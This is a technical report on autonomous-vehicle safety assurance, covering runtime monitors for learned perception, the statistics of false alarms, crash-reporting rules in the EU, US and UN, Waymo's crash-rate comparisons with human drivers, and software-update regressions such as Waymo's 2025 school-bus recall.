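Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, guard a learned driving model with a conventional lidar detector. Geometry guarantees that this detector will find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres. The detector is then certain to find an object 1.1 metres tall from 40 metres away, but one half a metre tall only from 10 metres. With the braking values above, the car could drive at up to 83 km/h and still stop for the taller object, but at no more than 38 km/h for the lower one.

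If the learned model overlooks an obstacle, the lidar software brakes. An earlier version braked for every obstacle in view. Bansal and colleagues let the lidar software use the learned model's lane boundaries, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. They prove that this preserves the guarantee as long as obstacle detection is the only function that fails. They also prove that the lidar software must not use any learned output that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then make both fail.

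The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. It also does not cover a low sun disrupting lane and obstacle detection at once, which could happen because both use the same sensors.

### Operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs

Without a verified detector, engineers must rely on indirect signs of failure. One kind of monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds runways in camera images. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, at a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within limits for sideways position and attitude. Engineers can verify such rules, but the monitor can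 apply a rule only if it has the necessary measurement. It could not check the ODD's requirement for clear weather because the data contained no weather information.

Other monitors detect inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues measured each training image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixels are). Their monitor rejects any new image with an extreme value on any of these measures.

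A network's internal values, called features, reveal more about the content of an image. For an image with features z, a common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, the distance is 8.9, because that combination is rare in the training data.

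An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The monitor calculates the reconstruction error

e = ‖x − x̂‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original image x and the copy x̂. An autoencoder trained on clear roads will usually rebuild a foggy one badly, so e will be large. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore struggle with an image that the detector handles well, or the reverse.

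### Uncertainty and consistency

Engineers can train several detectors and measure how much they disagree. For M detectors, the variance of their confidence in a possible pedestrian is

σ² = (1/M) × Σ (pₘ − p̄)²,

where pₘ is the confidence of detector m and p̄ is the average. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 have an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which might trigger an alarm. Running five detectors takes about five times as much computing. If none of them saw a wheelchair user in training, all five may also agree that nobody is there. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs only one network, which the computer runs several times with random parts switched off.

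Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin. Engineers measure the detector's errors on n test examples, sort them from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of failures they accept. For n = 999 and α = 5%, this is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres and the detector places a pedestrian 20 metres away, the car should plan for a distance of 18.2 to 21.8 metres. Such intervals contain the true distance at least 95% of the time if new images come from the same source as the test examples. This rate is an average across all cases, so it may be much lower for some groups, such as road workers. The method also gives no interval for a pedestrian the detector misses.

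Consistency checks compare outputs over time. A pedestrian should not vanish in one frame and return in the next, and a car should not turn into a bicycle. In Tempe, the system kept changing the victim's label for about four seconds, so a consistency check could have triggered braking well before the crash. Such a check cannot find a person the detector never reports, which requires another source of data. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera's output with lidar or a second camera.

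### York's learned monitor

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to estimate how well another network can perform in the current conditions. They started with 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs, which a classifier read with 98% accuracy. They then added haze and blur at five levels each (including none). For haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

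x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε sets the strength. This gave 25 sets with a total of 102,750 images.

The team measured the classifier's accuracy on each set and used it to assign the set a safety level. The car may drive normally if accuracy is above 70%, must limit its speed if it is between 40% and 70%, and must stop driving itself if it is below 40%. A second network, the monitor, learned to recognise the safety level from a single image and was correct for 92% of the test images.

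This result is weaker than it looks. Fifteen of the 25 sets were at the normal level, so a monitor that always chose "normal" would have scored about 60%. The team also shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test data, so versions of the same sign could appear in both. The haze and blur were artificial and covered each image evenly. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would only recognise poor conditions, not whether the classifier had misread a particular sign, and the classifier may misread almost 30% of signs at the normal level.

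The three levels are still a good idea, because a false alarm that only lowers the speed does much less harm than one that stops the car.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. A detector can also fail to learn a sign that the training data covered well, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images has little chance of noticing that failure.

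A monitor can also reject a correct detection. SMIRK's monitor rejected the road worker as unfamiliar in many images where the detector had found him.

Dario and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The detector made an error in 20.2% of the images by missing the runway, placing it too inaccurately or reporting a false one. They tested the two monitors described above and a third that compares the detector's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The last column below shows how many errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random. All figures are percentages of the 2,212 images.

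| What the monitor checks | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Detector's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The error rate on the images they accepted was still 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% without any monitor. Only the check of internal values was clearly better than chance.

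The result was different when the team degraded the images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected all of them, while the check of internal values caught only about one error in 17. With the weakest noise, the monitor for unfamiliar images still rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68%. The experiment shows that a monitor can recognise damaged images very well and still be almost useless for finding errors in ordinary ones. The monitors were deliberately simple and the detector was small, so better versions may do more.

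*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained directly on a person detector's failures. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the detector's features and those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. A small angle suggests that the detector has found everyone in the image. On 2,693 everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of people. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. With each of three monitors that detect unfamiliar images, the figure was 65.1–65.5%.

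Part of this advantage comes from training on labelled failures, which those three monitors did not have. A simpler monitor trained on such labels reached 69.1%. In Zimmermann and colleagues' results, their monitor averaged 34.2% in unfamiliar visual styles, compared with 29.1% without a monitor, although they conclude that it also achieves about 85% there. The 34.2% average includes cartoons and tattoos, which have little relevance to driving. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%.

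### One real alarm in a thousand

In the runway test, one image in five produced an error. Dangerous errors on the road should be far rarer, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors but raises an alarm on 1% of correct frames. In 100 million frames, the monitor catches 950 of the 1,000 errors and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

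At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds and a real one about every three hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 105,000 correct frames.

Tests with many degraded images hide this problem. LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated Kaakai and Raffi's brightness and blur monitors on 11,000 photographs of car welds. The monitors detected 90–100% of the degraded images, and 68–79% of their alarms were correct. If degraded images are rarer in the factory than in the test, a smaller share of the same monitors' alarms will be correct there.

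Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning, but they did not test this. Engineers can also require two sensors to agree. The table uses an assumed rate of one dangerous error per 100,000 cases. A case is a single frame, except in the last two rows, where it is a group of three successive frames.

| When the car reacts | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms |
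|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,050 |
| Camera and lidar monitors both raise an alarm, with independent errors | 90% | 0.01% | 1 in 12 |
| Same, but the lidar monitor repeats a tenth of the camera monitor's false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 110 |
| Alarms in three successive frames, with independent errors | 86% | 0.0001% | 9 in 10 |
| Same, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing in the next frame | 86% | 0.64% | 1 in 750 |

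False alarms tend to come in runs, as missed detections do, so waiting for three frames in a row removes fewer of them than it would if frames were independent. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, independence would give a rate of 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, the rate is 1% × 80% × 80%, or 0.64%, which is only slightly better than using a single frame. Shared causes also limit the gain from a second sensor, as they do for obstacle detectors on trains.

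Waiting for two more frames at ten frames a second also delays braking by 0.2 seconds. In the van scenario, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time, which is its entire safety margin.

Even the best row in the table may have too many false alarms for emergency stops. One false alarm per million groups of three frames amounts to one every 83 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 16 hours a day would make about 190 needless emergency stops a day, each with some risk of a rear-end crash.

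### What a safety case has to show

A manufacturer may want to argue that a monitor makes its detector 20 times safer by catching 95% of errors. To support the 95% figure with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need to test the monitor on 59 independent dangerous errors and show that it caught them all. A monitor that catches exactly 95% of errors would pass this test just under 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). At 10 frames per second and one error in 100,000 frames, collecting 59 errors would take at least 164 hours of driving, and much longer if errors come in runs. Testing with artificial haze produces errors faster, but the result then applies only to haze.

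The errors used to test the monitor must also resemble those that occur in service. If the monitor catches 95% of errors by day and none at dusk, and 30% of dangerous errors happen at dusk, it catches only 66.5% of them overall. It then cuts undetected dangerous errors by a factor of about three, not the 20 implied by the daytime rate. Kaakai and Raffi list the absence of dangerous shared failures between monitor and model as a design principle. That absence is harder to show if the monitor uses the same camera, training images or features as the detector.

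F3269's rule on assurance levels creates another difficulty for learned monitors, because if a detector's makers cannot demonstrate the high assurance level it needs, they usually cannot demonstrate it for a second neural network either. A verified lidar detector can support a strong claim about a limited set of obstacles, whereas a learned monitor can cover more situations but gives the safety case only as much support as statistical tests allow.

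The whole vehicle needs testing too, because a monitor's benefit depends on what happens after an alarm. SMIRK's monitor prevents ghost braking by discarding doubtful detections, which is the wrong response when the pedestrian is real. Engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the crashes it prevents, the crashes it causes and the needless interventions. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. They also describe an experiment in which four combined monitors kept a taxiing aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would have steered it off.

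These tests should include the monitor's delay. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor runs a large vision network alongside the detector, and they have not yet measured how long this takes.

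## Field reports and crash rates after deployment

An onboard monitor checks only one moment of one drive, so the manufacturer has to collect evidence from all its vehicles over months and years to find out whether the fleet is as safe as claimed in its safety case. The term for this in EU law is in-service monitoring. The manufacturer must also pass part of this evidence on to the authorities, which is called in-service reporting.

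### What makers must report

The EU's 2022 regulation defines a critical occurrence as a collision that occurs while the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged and in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds "a certain threshold". The manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay. The definition gives no figure for the damage, so one manufacturer could report minor damage that another would not.

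The manufacturer has one month to report certain problems that it must remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) or failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary. If it changes the system because of a serious new safety issue, it must also describe any scenario it had not anticipated. Each year it reports totals per hour or kilometre, which also cover cybersecurity, misuse by passengers, repairs and tampering. In this report, it must show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval.

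Since 2021, the United States has collected crash reports under the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the order applies if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A company has five days to report a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away or any collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report other crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved.

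The order defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and a cyclist swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi may count as involved even though it touched no one. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or an unverified complaint.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, 2,810 of them subject to the five-day deadline. The agency amended the order in April 2025 to exclude many minor crashes, such as another car gently bumping a stationary robotaxi. The number of reports could therefore fall after that change even if the cars drove no better.

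UN Regulation No 185 is not yet in force, so nobody reports under it. The UN rules provide for both periodic reports and reports on individual occurrences, and UNECE lists draft guidance with templates and thresholds for critical occurrences.

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US Standing General Order | UN Regulation No 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Notification without delay | Report within five days | Report on a critical occurrence |
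| Less serious events | One month for certain problems that need a remedy | Monthly report on lesser crashes | Report if the event meets the definitions in an annex |
| Near miss without contact | A non-critical occurrence | No report | Possibly, if it reveals an unreasonable risk |
| Overall performance | Yearly report with rates per hour or kilometre | No regular report | Periodic report |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected to the UN thresholds. It argued that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and pointed out that a car may need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. The group asked for the thresholds of the US order instead. These would solve the first problem, since only a trip to hospital counts, but not the second, since the order also requires a report when an automated vehicle is towed.

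The UN rules may also miss some dangerous events. According to a proposal that the engineering association SAE submitted to UNECE in April 2026, manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. They would not have to report a robotaxi merely for coming to a stable stop on a level crossing. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would remove reduced safety margins from the guidance on reportable performance problems. Manufacturers would then not have to report ordinary variation, but a shrinking margin is one of the few warnings available before a crash.

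Some failures affect many vehicles at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. A car that blocks a junction without hitting anything produces no crash report, although it may delay an ambulance. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

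### One near miss, from trigger to report

UN rules require two kinds of onboard recorder. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar values around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the automated driving system was active and what it did. GlobalAutoRegs lists Regulations No 160 and 169 for event data recorders and No 157 for the DSSAD. Under No 157, the log includes each activation, request for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvre and detected collision, with the time and software version.

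Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in front of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. The robotaxi's detector misses one frame, so the brakes act 0.1 seconds late, and the car stops 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian instead of 2.8.

The event data recorder probably saves no data. For cars, one of its triggers is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, which usually means an impact. Braking at 8 m/s² changes the speed by only 4.3 km/h in that time. A DSSAD like the one in Regulation No 157 would record the start and end of the emergency manoeuvre. An investigator could see from this record that the car braked hard, but not that the detector had missed a frame.

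The company therefore needs its own trigger for saving data. Whenever a car brakes harder than 6 m/s², it might save the camera and lidar data, along with the detector's output for the previous 20 seconds. An analyst then checks that the pedestrian was real, finds the frame where the detector missed them, and searches the fleet's recordings for similar cases. Perhaps most of these cases involve pedestrians wearing dark coats at dusk.

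The analyst then adds the event to a safety performance indicator, a measurement used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the claim is that the fleet has at most two such near misses per million kilometres, and it records six in its first million. If the claim were true, the chance of recording six or more would be at most 1.7%. The company should investigate, even though nobody has been hurt.

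In the EU, an emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision is a non-critical occurrence, which the manufacturer would normally include in its yearly figures. If analysis reveals a serious new problem and the manufacturer changes the system, the one-month reporting deadline applies. In the United States, a company has five days to report a crash in which its car touches a pedestrian, but it need not report a near miss. In May 2026, NHTSA said in response to comments on its reporting rules that including near misses would increase the burden on companies.

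Access to the recordings is also in dispute. The draft Global Technical Regulation would give "authorized entities" access to DSSAD data, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft did not define these entities or the legal process for obtaining access. The group also worried about showing location data on the car's screen. These privacy concerns are reasonable, but investigators still need a way to get the data without relying on the company's goodwill.

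A recording can also end too soon. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. A recording that ended at the first stop would have missed the dragging. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's list of open questions for the UN working group includes what a vehicle should record and report after it reaches a mitigated risk condition.

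### Crashes, near misses and broken rules

Crash and injury counts are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators count events that may come before harm, such as near misses, hard braking and traffic violations. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes seven event categories, from collisions and near-collisions down to violations of road rules. It also divides collisions into five severity levels. The lowest is a light contact that nobody reports to the police, and the highest includes serious injuries and deaths.

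A fleet can detect changes in risk sooner from leading indicators, such as near misses, than from crashes. If near misses are a thousand times as common as serious crashes, it can detect a doubling of the near-miss rate in about a thousandth of the distance it would need to detect a doubling of the serious-crash rate. But near misses are useful evidence only if their rate rises and falls with the risk of a crash. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe would probably have reduced hard stops while making the car more dangerous. A company that rewards its engineers for fewer hard stops may also make its cars more dangerous.

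Violations can reveal a hazard that crash rates miss. By late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its school buses to record about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. No child had been hit, so the cases did not appear in any crash rate, but they led to a recall.

### What a score of 0.883 means

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission gave the UN working group results from a test of two possible indicators, distance headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead) and time to collision. The data came from SHRP 2, a large US study of volunteers' everyday driving, and contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

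The Commission used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Distance headway had an AUC of 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

These scores justify further work on both indicators because each is clearly related to crashes. However, the scores do not give the probability that a close approach will end in a crash. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes but also flags 20% of normal driving, and one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash. The system would flag about 25,000 normal stretches for every crash it caught. A company would need a much stricter threshold to treat the flagged events as near misses.

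The AUC also depends on how long before the crash the researchers measure the indicator. The distance to the other vehicle falls to zero at impact, so an indicator looks better the closer to the crash they measure it. To support its use as an early warning, they would have to show that it works while the driver or the ADS still has time to act. Crashes are also easier to distinguish from normal driving than from near-crashes, in which the vehicles come close but someone reacts in time.

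The drivers in SHRP 2 were human, and an ADS may crash for different reasons. An update could make a robotaxi keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which would improve its headway indicator, while making it worse at detecting pedestrians at night. The best test of an indicator would be to check, across several fleets and software versions, whether crashes increase after the indicator rises.

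### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) covers crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver on board in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, took these crashes from the reports to NHTSA and calculated human crash rates from police reports and traffic volumes. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

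| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions with a reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions with an airbag deployment | 91% | 76–98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |

Injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those with cyclists and motorcyclists 82% less frequent. The study found that Waymo was not significantly worse in any of 11 crash types, though some types had too few crashes to show that it was better.

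Waymo publishes more recent figures on its own safety website. It reports 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo uses similar methods for these figures, but journal reviewers do not check each update.

The result for serious injuries shows how the statistics work. At human rates, the benchmark predicts about 13 such crashes in 56.7 million miles, and Waymo had two. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution:

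P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ/k!,

where μ is the expected number and P(k) is the probability of exactly k crashes. With μ = 13, the probability of two or fewer is

e^(−13) × (1 + 13 + 13²/2) ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 4,500. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

The size of the difference is much less certain. Two observed crashes are compatible with a true average between 0.24 and 7.2 at 95% confidence. Dividing these limits by 13 gives 2–56% of the human rate, a reduction of 44–98%. The published interval is slightly wider, probably because it also allows for uncertainty in the human rate.

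By the same calculation, the difference would stop being statistically significant if the correct human benchmark were about 7 crashes instead of 13. On the best estimate, Waymo would be no better than human drivers if the correct benchmark were 2.

### Disputes over the comparison

**Unreported crashes.** Police records understate crashes by human drivers, as RAND's figures also showed. NHTSA has estimated that they miss about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this, so part of the reported advantage depends on an estimate. Without the adjustment, an 80% reduction would be 71%. The serious-injury comparison does not use the adjustment.

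Counting human drivers' crashes instead of crashed vehicles is a related error that can make them look too safe. For example, 1,000 two-car crashes in a billion miles amount to one crash but two crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the right comparison is with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile.

Comparisons of crash rates can mislead if robotaxis and human drivers use different roads or drive at different times. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways, and night driving is more dangerous than day driving. Kusano and colleagues matched the type of vehicle, type of road and location, but differences in hours and weather can remain. Suppose human drivers have two serious crashes per ten million miles by day and six at night. If they drive 30% of their miles at night and the robotaxis drive 20%, the unadjusted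 human rate is 3.2, but the rate adjusted to the robotaxis' share of night driving is 2.8. The unadjusted rate is 14% too high, which matters but is far too small an error to explain a reduction of 85%.

The crash counts include cases where another driver hits a stationary Waymo. Counting every crash on both sides of the comparison avoids arguments about blame, but it doesn't show how often the robotaxi caused the harm. Insurance claims help with that question, because an insurer normally pays a liability claim only when its customer is at least partly responsible.

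Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with claims data from the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected from the human benchmark, and nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 90% and 86%.

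The study addresses the objection about fault better than the one about independence, because Waymo's own researchers took part in the analysis, although the benchmark came from an insurer. Legal responsibility also doesn't cover every cause of a crash. A robotaxi that brakes for no reason may contribute to a crash for which the following driver has to pay.

A crash total that combines minor and serious crashes can hide a rise in the worst ones. Waymo's separate figures for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries largely solve this problem, but not for deaths.

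At the US death rate that RAND used, 127 million miles of human driving would result in about 1.4 deaths on average, with a one-in-four chance of none. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With so few expected deaths, having one such crash or none would not show whether the fleet's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Showing this would take at least several hundred million miles.

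**Analysis by the company itself.** Waymo chooses the benchmark, supplies the mileage and employs the researchers. Outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo's crash reports are public and it publishes data for download. They cannot independently measure the mileage, but a modest error in it would change the result little. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the number of serious crashes expected at the benchmark rate would be 11.8 instead of 13.

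A company that left crashes out of its reports would make its crash rate look lower than it is. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amended US order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting. The concern is realistic, since Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had not mentioned that its car dragged a pedestrian. Serious crashes are hard to hide because police, hospitals and witnesses know of them, so under-reporting affects the figures for serious injuries less than those for minor damage.

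In *RAVE Checklist* (2024), Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues give 15 recommendations for comparing automated and human driving after deployment. The recommendations for RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) cover data quality, openness about methods and careful interpretation, including whether the automated and human data count the same kind of crash under similar conditions. Some of the authors work for Waymo, and others for universities and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. A study can follow the whole checklist and still reach a wrong result, but the checklist makes it easier for readers to see where the study might have gone wrong.

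The comparison is also with average human drivers, including drunk ones. If alcohol played a part in 41% of the benchmark's serious crashes, removing those crashes would leave about 7.7. The difference from Waymo's two would still be statistically significant, but only just. The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the city streets they served, but weaker that they match a careful, sober driver in every respect. It also provides little information about motorways, where Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public only in November 2025.

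### Other operators

Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's cars are safe, because they have different sensors, software, operating areas and staff. In September 2023 Cruise also reported favourable figures, with 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. California suspended Cruise's permits the following month. A million miles was enough to compare minor collisions but far too little to show how the car would behave after an unusual crash.

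A new operator would need to drive about 13 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of these crashes is lower than the human rate in Waymo's study. Even at the human rate, an operator would have a 63% chance of driving two million miles without such a crash.

Many operators have not published enough to allow even a rough comparison with human drivers. Tesla withheld descriptions of its Austin robotaxi crashes as confidential business information in the public versions of its 2025 reports. Its early service also had an employee on board who could intervene, so the crash rate reflected the car and the employee together. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, publishes total rides and kilometres, but not a list of crashes that outsiders could compare with those of human drivers on the same streets.

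Ranking companies by their number of reports to NHTSA would be a mistake, because the order does not require them to report how far their fleets drove, and a company whose cars automatically transmit data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for complaints. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not currently designed to support normalised figures. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent rule, which could require companies to report monthly miles for each city. The EU already requires manufacturers to report rates per hour or kilometre to the authorities, but the reporting rules do not require anyone to publish them.

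## Software updates, recalls and whether the fixes work

When a field report reveals a weakness, the manufacturer has to correct it in every vehicle without introducing a new weakness. If a robotaxi company finds that its detector tends to miss pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, for example, the correction takes seven steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Step | In the dark-coat example | How it can fail |
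|---|---|---|
| Find the event | Hard braking triggers a recording | A car that never brakes records nothing |
| Find the root cause | Engineers replay the recording with other coats and other light | They blame the coat when the low light is enough |
| Add scenarios to the library | They add a family of dusk crossings with varied coats, speeds and distances | They add only the original event |
| Change the system | They retrain the detector, or add a rule to drive more slowly at dusk | The change affects other behaviour |
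| Run regression tests | They repeat the old scenarios along with the new ones | No old scenario covers the behaviour that the change breaks |
| Release in stages | Fifty cars get the new version first | Fifty cars drive too little to reveal a rare flaw |
| Check in service | Analysts compare near-miss rates before and after | They stop counting too soon |

Checking that a software fix works can take a long time. If faulty software illegally passes one stopped school bus in 500, it takes 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a new version is any better. Showing a 90% improvement takes 15,000 violation-free encounters.

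### How a fix breaks something else

A regression is a failure at something the previous version did correctly. Retraining can cause one because the same weights process every kind of image. The training algorithm reduces the average loss, so if engineers add thousands of dusk images, a larger gain at dusk may outweigh slightly worse results for wheelchair users in daylight. A network that trains only on the new images can lose much of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers therefore mix old examples with new ones.

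An updated detector can fail in fewer test scenes overall but still fail in some that the old version handled correctly. If failures fall from 100 to 80 in 10,000 scenes, the update may have corrected 60 failures and introduced 40 others, so engineers have to compare the versions scene by scene. Some differences will be due to chance. If each simulated scenario has a 0.1% probability of failing at random, about ten of 10,000 will do so in any run, and engineers should repeat the failed scenarios before looking for a cause.

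Changing one component can make an unchanged one perform worse. If a new detector picks up pedestrians earlier but less consistently, a planner that worked well with the old detector may start braking unnecessarily.

### When an update needs fresh approval

UN Regulation No 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs an audited software update management system, and the system's certificate lasts at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects a type-approved system. The manufacturer considers whether the approval documents would need to change, whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the update adds, alters or disables any functions.

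If a software update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to notify the authority, which can accept the change, ask for more tests, or require an extension or a new approval. Otherwise the manufacturer can release the update and keep its reasoning on file for auditors. Approved software carries an identification number, which changes when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars with different neural network weights can therefore have the same number if the manufacturer judged the difference irrelevant to the approval.

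This works well for an update that raises a system's top speed, because the approval documents state that speed. Retraining is harder to classify. It may change all the weights without adding a function or making any document incorrect, in which case it is debatable whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. Requiring fresh approval every time could delay the repair of a dangerous fault by weeks. As a compromise, the authority could agree a set of regression tests in advance and reassess only updates that fail them or widen the ODD.

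The United States does not apply Regulation No 156, so Waymo decides for itself when to release software.

### The school-bus recall of 2025

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until it turns them off. Waymo's cars have a feature that makes way for priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. The feature was older than the update, so this was a regression caused by a change elsewhere in the software.

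The first known case, which Waymo identified through its monitoring, happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Atlanta incident on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other cases were likely.

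Waymo at first gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident, saying that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign "were not visible" (The Washington Times, 2025). If so, correcting the conflict between waiting and making way might not have prevented it.

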